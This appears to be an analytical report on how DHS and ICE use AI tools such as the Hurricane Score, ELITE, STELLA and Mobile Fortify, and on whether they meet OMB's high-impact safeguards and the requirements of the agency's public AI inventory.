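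Starting in 2019, the Hurricane Score rated people in immigration proceedings from one to five on their risk of absconding, or disappearing before their case was over. ICE officers could use the rating when deciding how to handle people living in the community while their cases were pending. A score like this is hard to check afterwards, because if officers closely supervise a person rated five and the person never absconds, the score may have been wrong or the supervision may have worked.

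ICE retired the Hurricane Score in 2026. Wilkinson (2026), in *ICE plans AI assistant to have role in use case development*, notes that some of ICE's AI uses had been more successful than others, then mentions that the agency retired a system matching the score's description and a tool for screening job applicants' résumés. She does not give ICE's reason for retiring either one.

### A contract to watch a million people

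ICE's planning documents for the $125 million Thomson Reuters contract describe continuous monitoring, meant to spot potentially criminal and fraudulent behaviour "before crime and fraud can materialize". The agency asked potential suppliers about:

- their own proprietary data
- court and property records
- social media posts
- international travel and location data
- supply chain information

The service would return alerts to ICE. How far it will rely on AI is still unclear.

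The idea goes back at least six years. Democracy Forward, a legal group that also represents EPIC in its lawsuit, obtained the contract for an earlier version through a public records request and shared it exclusively with FedScoop. *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the contract, with the defence technology company CACI, ran from September 2020 to March 2025, with about $106 million committed. CACI had to supply real-time data from many sources, including the "deep web", the part of the internet that ordinary search engines don't reach. The system had to be able to follow a million people, and ICE wanted to share what it learned with partners abroad.

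Democracy Forward opposes the administration, but its politics don't make the papers less reliable, because they are the government's own. They also complicate criticism of the present government, because the monitoring began under the first Trump administration and continued throughout Biden's term. The redacted papers set out what ICE ordered from CACI. The number of people actually monitored and the number of crimes this prevented would be much better evidence of whether the new contract is worth the money.

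More than 50 companies responded to ICE's first inquiry, but the agency then changed the requirements and announced in July 2026 that it would deal only with Thomson Reuters. It withdrew that plan in August, citing industry feedback that it did not publish. In September, it awarded the contract to Thomson Reuters and said it had received one offer.

Patrick Eddington, one of the critics Wilkinson interviewed, said research shows that nobody can consistently predict who will become a criminal. Prediction is even harder when few of the people monitored will commit a crime. If ICE monitored a million people and 1% of them went on to commit a crime, software that identified 90% of that group and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else would flag 9,000 people correctly and 49,500 wrongly. The balance would improve if ICE mainly monitored people it already had good reason to suspect, and the CACI contract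 did refer to "known or suspected crime". When asked what safeguards would prevent misuse, a DHS spokesperson declined to comment on "law enforcement sensitive methods".

### STELLA and AI agents

ICE's developers will use a platform called STELLA (Secure Technology Environment for Large Language Agents) to build and test other AI tools. It will give them access to large language models, security checks and a way to experiment with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and a model uses them to write its answer. FedScoop was first to report on STELLA, in January 2026, before it appeared in the inventory later that month as the ICE Enterprise AI Assistant.

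ICE expected to release a first version of STELLA in summer 2026, but the July inventory listed it as not yet deployed. In its September reply to a FedScoop records request, ICE did not disclose the system's accuracy, how often it produces made-up information, which AI companies helped develop it or what ICE data was used to train it. ICE said the information was "still being written" and that the agency had not settled on the models or the design.

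That answer is reasonable on accuracy, because nobody can measure the error rate of a system whose models haven't been chosen. It is less convincing on the companies involved, since ICE had been developing the platform all year and presumably knew which companies it was working with. STELLA's effect on immigrants will depend on what the developers build with it, and ICE told FedScoop that it may list those later tools separately in the inventory.

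The word "agents" in STELLA's name is also odd, because ICE's chief information officer, Dustin Goetz, said of AI agents in May, "We are not using a lot of those features," and added that ICE was not planning to. AI agents are systems that carry out a series of steps with little supervision, such as searching several databases and then filling in a form. FedScoop noted that the term has no agreed definition, so Goetz may have meant something narrower than the people who named STELLA did.

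## Have the riskiest systems met the required safeguards?

OMB requires extra safeguards for high-impact AI, but each agency decides which of its own tools are high-impact. DHS has used that discretion to exempt nearly half of the active systems that might have needed the safeguards. It also started using some high-impact tools months before the safeguards were ready, including Mobile Fortify, the phone app that immigration officers use to scan faces in the street.

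### How OMB's test works

Vought's April 2025 memo gives agencies a starting list of 15 risky categories, several of which describe everyday work at DHS. For law enforcement, the list includes identifying people by face or fingerprint, tracking their location, following vehicles over time in public places, monitoring social media and forecasting crime. It also covers assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals, screening applicants for federal jobs, and translating conversations that directly inform a government decision.

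OMB presumes that AI uses in these categories are high-impact. An agency can overturn the presumption by ruling that the AI's output is not "a principal basis" for anything that significantly affects people's rights or safety. An official must put that ruling in writing and notify the agency's chief AI officer, who can reverse it at any time. The agency must also publish a summary of the ruling and the reason for it, as far as the law allows.

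A high-impact tool must meet seven minimum practices:

- testing before deployment that reflects what is likely to happen in real use
- an impact assessment, which covers the data and the effects on privacy and civil rights and includes a review by someone in the agency who didn't help develop the tool
- continuing monitoring for poor performance and harm
- training for the people who operate it
- human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable to limit serious harm
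- human review and a chance to appeal for the people affected, when appropriate
- a way for users and the public to give feedback, where appropriate

The practices are a little weaker than those of 2024. OMB's earlier memo explicitly required agencies to check whether a system performed worse for some demographic groups, and the 2025 memo does not, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). Impact assessments must still describe any data about legally protected groups.

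Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were following the practices. They had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact tool that fell short. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. Agencies must still let people opt out of a pilot when possible and apply the safeguards where practicable.

The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular tool if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. OMB sets more conditions for this waiver than DHS did for a similar one in its revised directive, which Wilkinson reported on in October. OMB requires the officer to report a waiver to it within 30 days, recertify the waiver every year and publish a summary.

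### The same argument in 2024

Critics had already objected to how DHS applied the phrase "a principal basis" under the Biden administration's rules. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* argued that an AI output can be a principal basis if it is one important factor in a decision, even if it isn't the main one. DHS had at first presumed that every immigration use was rights-impacting, but then reversed many of those labels, apparently because a person would review the AI's output.

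ICE, for example, had tools that translated and extracted information from emails and mobile phones. DHS ruled that they were not rights-impacting because a human reviewed the output, though that output could be used in a prosecution. Just Security added that people tend to defer to automated results, which makes their review a weaker protection than it seems.

That objection is sound, but it applies widely. If every tool that informs an officer needs the full safeguards, then so does almost every tool in immigration enforcement, and the article more or less accepts this. An agency with limited staff might then give the most dangerous systems less attention. OMB settled one part of the argument in 2025 by telling agencies that a tool can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so human review alone doesn't justify an exemption.

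DHS has nevertheless kept its exemption for CBP's autonomous surveillance towers, arguing that the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item it was trained to detect". Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go. This is convincing about the decision to send agents but less so about any arrest that follows, because agents who reach the spot can see for themselves who is there. Froude, an analyst at Democracy Forward writing in a personal capacity, goes too far in claiming that DHS has declined to class its AI-driven immigration enforcement tools as high-impact. Mobile Fortify and dozens of other DHS systems have that label.

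The Hurricane Score, which rated people's risk of absconding, shows how labeling a system rights-impacting can lead to more testing for bias. DHS gave it that label in 2024. Hysen's team reviewed it and found that ICE was not testing it enough for bias. Further tests found no demographic bias, and ICE agreed to keep checking.

### The January 2026 figures

The inventory that DHS published in January 2026 listed 205 active AI uses. FedScoop reported that the department classed 51 as high-impact, 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not" and 108 as not high-impact. DHS therefore exempted 47% of the 97 uses that were high-impact or presumed to be.

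The equivalent share in December 2024 was about 41%, since Hysen had labelled 39 uses as rights- or safety-impacting and exempted another 27. The categories have changed a little, so the comparison is rough, but DHS was already exempting many uses before the Trump administration took over. A high share doesn't prove evasion, because OMB wrote a broad list and expected agencies to take some harmless tools off it.

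For most of the 46, the reason DHS gave was that the technology only supported a decision and was not the principal basis for it. Varoon Mathur, a former senior adviser on AI at OMB, told FedScoop that the classifications and the lack of identified safeguards were "jarring to see". Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at Brookings, called OMB's wording "a pretty high definitional bar".

Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) gives a total of 238 uses, 33 more than the total of FedScoop's figures. The most likely explanation is that Nextgov counted every entry on the list, including retired tools, while FedScoop counted only active ones. Nextgov also counted more uses at ICE, 51 compared with the nearly 45 that FedScoop later reported. But neither outlet explains the gap, and Nextgov describes all 238 uses as deployed.

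Nextgov counted 86 law enforcement uses, 35 of them high-impact. The minimum practices were not required for the other 51.

### Does the exemption for ELITE hold up?

ELITE, the Palantir tool that helps ICE officers find people, is among the 46 exempted uses. According to EconoTimes, DHS argues that the tool outputs only addresses and says that officers review and validate the leads before deciding what to do.

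Vought's memo gives some support to the argument about addresses, because it covers only those functions of a system that rely on AI. If ELITE's language model only copies addresses out of warrants and rap sheets, DHS can judge that step separately from the map that officers see.

But an address can be the main reason officers go to a particular door. The address the model extracts changes little if officers usually have the same one from another source. If it is often the only recent address they have, though, it is hard to see how it wouldn't be a principal basis for the visit, which can have a significant effect on whoever lives there. In its stated reasons, DHS doesn't say how often officers rely on the extracted address alone.

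The officers' review helps only if they check the address against something else. 404 Media described a "confidence score" for each address, and if AI produces that score, the tool outputs more than addresses. A case can be made for the exemption, but DHS has given too little evidence for it.

### What Mobile Fortify lacked while officers were using it

DHS listed Mobile Fortify as high-impact for both ICE and CBP, so it accepted that the app needed the safeguards. By January 2026 officers had been using it for eight months. ICE's entry, as FedScoop reported, showed that the agency had not yet:

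- completed the impact assessment or identified the app's potential impacts
- finished the monitoring that would alert it to security problems or violations of privacy and civil liberties
- established a fail-safe to reduce the risk of significant harm
- set up a way for people to appeal

MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that operator training and the independent evaluation were also unfinished. ICE's licence plate scanning tool had the same two gaps and also lacked a completed impact assessment and a fail-safe.

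ICE had not yet missed OMB's April deadline. But the memo also requires agencies to complete the impact assessment "before deploying any high-impact AI use case", and ICE began using the app in May 2025, the month after OMB issued the memo. DHS could argue that agencies had 365 days to meet every requirement, including the assessment. Even so, officers scanned people for eight months before ICE had an appeal process for anyone the app got wrong.

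ICE says it doesn't train, test or evaluate the matching models, which run on CBP's systems. CBP lists its own matching systems as high-impact, according to Biometric Update, so those systems need safeguards too. OMB still requires an agency that lacks access to a model to test it some other way, such as by submitting queries and checking the results. ICE has good reason to do that, because CBP built its systems for travellers, not for street stops.

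The app also had no privacy impact assessment of its own, which is separate from OMB's AI assessment. A coalition letter published by EPIC (2025) cites an internal DHS analysis that found a privacy impact assessment was required. Privacy officers at ICE and CBP decided that existing documents for other systems were sufficient.

### The July 2026 revision

DHS posted a revised inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had generally filled in the safeguard sections for its high-impact uses and had also changed the status of several tools.

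| Tool | Agency | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity | CBP | High-impact | Presumed high-impact but determined not; safeguard entries erased |
| Consular Consolidated Database | USCIS | High-impact | Presumed high-impact but determined not |
| Answer Engine | TSA | Not classed as high-impact | High-impact |
| License Plate Capture and Analysis | ICE | In operation, high-impact | Pilot; safeguard entries erased |
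| Real-Time Language Translation Services | ICE | Not yet deployed | Deployed since June 2025 |
| AI-assisted résumé screening | ICE | In use, high-impact | Retired |
| Hurricane Score | ICE | In use, high-impact | Retired |
| FLIR 280 HD, which detects people in distress in the water | Coast Guard | Pilot, high-impact | Retired |
| AskTSA, an assistant for customer service staff | TSA | Deployed | Deleted |

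FedScoop describes the revision as months past OMB's deadline. That April deadline was for putting the safeguards in place and documenting them, and OMB did not require a new public inventory by then. DHS may have met the deadline and published the revision later, or it may have kept running tools that it should have switched off. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that people should have "pretty big questions" about what happened between April and July. DHS could answer them by saying when it completed each safeguard, but it did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment, nor had it responded in January.

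CBP's downgrade of Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity is the hardest change to defend. The agency had filled in the safeguard sections, then erased them and gave no reason for the new classification. Tom Bowman, Anex-Ries's colleague, said CBP had done the work and then "deleted the evidence of it". OMB requires agencies to publish a justification for such a decision, so the blank entry looks like a breach of that rule unless DHS gave its reason elsewhere or had legal grounds to withhold it.

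DHS did explain its other downgrade, saying that the Consular Consolidated Database works as an advanced search of visa applicants' data and is not a principal basis for any decision. That explanation is open to dispute because USCIS officers use the tool's facial recognition to detect fraud.

DHS said the licence plate tool had been operational since September 2025, but ICE now calls it a pilot, which exempts it from the minimum practices. OMB's exemption is for a pilot of a "proposed" use, which does not fit well with a tool that investigators have used for months. ICE may have cut the programme back to a real trial, but it gave no explanation. It also removed the tool's safeguard entries. These had all been marked "in-progress", so little information was lost, but readers can no longer see which safeguards were unfinished.

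Other changes made the inventory more accurate. Bowman praised TSA's decision to classify Answer Engine, a screening tool, as high-impact, and said it showed that reclassification can work. But he disagreed with the department's claim that an appeal process was "not applicable", because a mistake could stop someone from travelling or lead to their detention.

Bowman also called the entry for ICE's translation tool "what a good disclosure looks like", because it names the supplier, the risks and the steps taken to reduce them. Yet ICE had used the tool in immigration interviews for a year before the public inventory listed it as deployed. In 2024, while ICE was still developing what appears to be the same tool, DHS ruled that it was not rights-impacting. If it is the same tool, DHS has since come to agree with its critics about it.

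ICE began using its résumé screener in January 2026 to score job applicants with OpenAI's GPT-4. The inventory published that month listed "pre-deployment testing," the impact assessment and the independent review as still under way. NBC News had just reported that an error in an AI résumé tool had sent ICE recruits to offices without training, but FedScoop could not establish whether it was the same tool. ICE had retired the screener by July. It may have done so because OMB requires agencies to stop using tools that don't comply with its rule, or because it found that the screener didn't work.

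DHS still did more than OMB requires, since OMB only encourages agencies to update their lists between annual inventories. Bowman credited the department for revisiting the list, and Anex-Ries said other agencies could learn from the attempt.

Mobile Fortify stayed in use and kept its high-impact label. According to EconoTimes, its entry was revised on 12 June to read, "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established". That work was unfinished in January. The entry gives no monitoring results or accuracy rate. EconoTimes does not report whether ICE had also completed the impact assessment, the fail-safe and the appeal process, and FedScoop's story on the revision doesn't discuss the app.

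### Two verdicts on the inventory

GAO found in February 2026 that the January inventory contained the required information, EconoTimes reports. The finding marks progress since GAO's earlier checks and probably follows from its 2023 recommendation to DHS about the inventory.

A complete inventory does not mean the safeguards are complete. ICE could pass a check of this kind by accurately recording that Mobile Fortify's impact assessment was unfinished. GAO did not establish whether the systems work well or what effects they have.

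Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) of the Brennan Center were much more critical in October. In *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, they argue that the entries contain too little detail for the public to assess the risks and effects of particular systems. That is compatible with GAO's finding, since DHS can complete every field and still tell readers very little. For example, its answer on monitoring for Mobile Fortify is one line long.

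They also argue that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards, which seems to contradict GAO. Both can be right, because GAO checked the January list, before CBP erased its safeguard entries and downgraded a tool without explanation. OMB also requires agencies to justify each exemption publicly, which goes beyond filling in the required fields.

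Checking the published entries can't reveal tools that DHS left off the list. In February 2025 the department's inspector general reported that DHS had initially omitted 66 uses of AI from its mandatory reporting, including ICE's facial recognition system, according to Nextgov. DHS had listed them in its internal inventory but had no formal justification for leaving them out of the public one.
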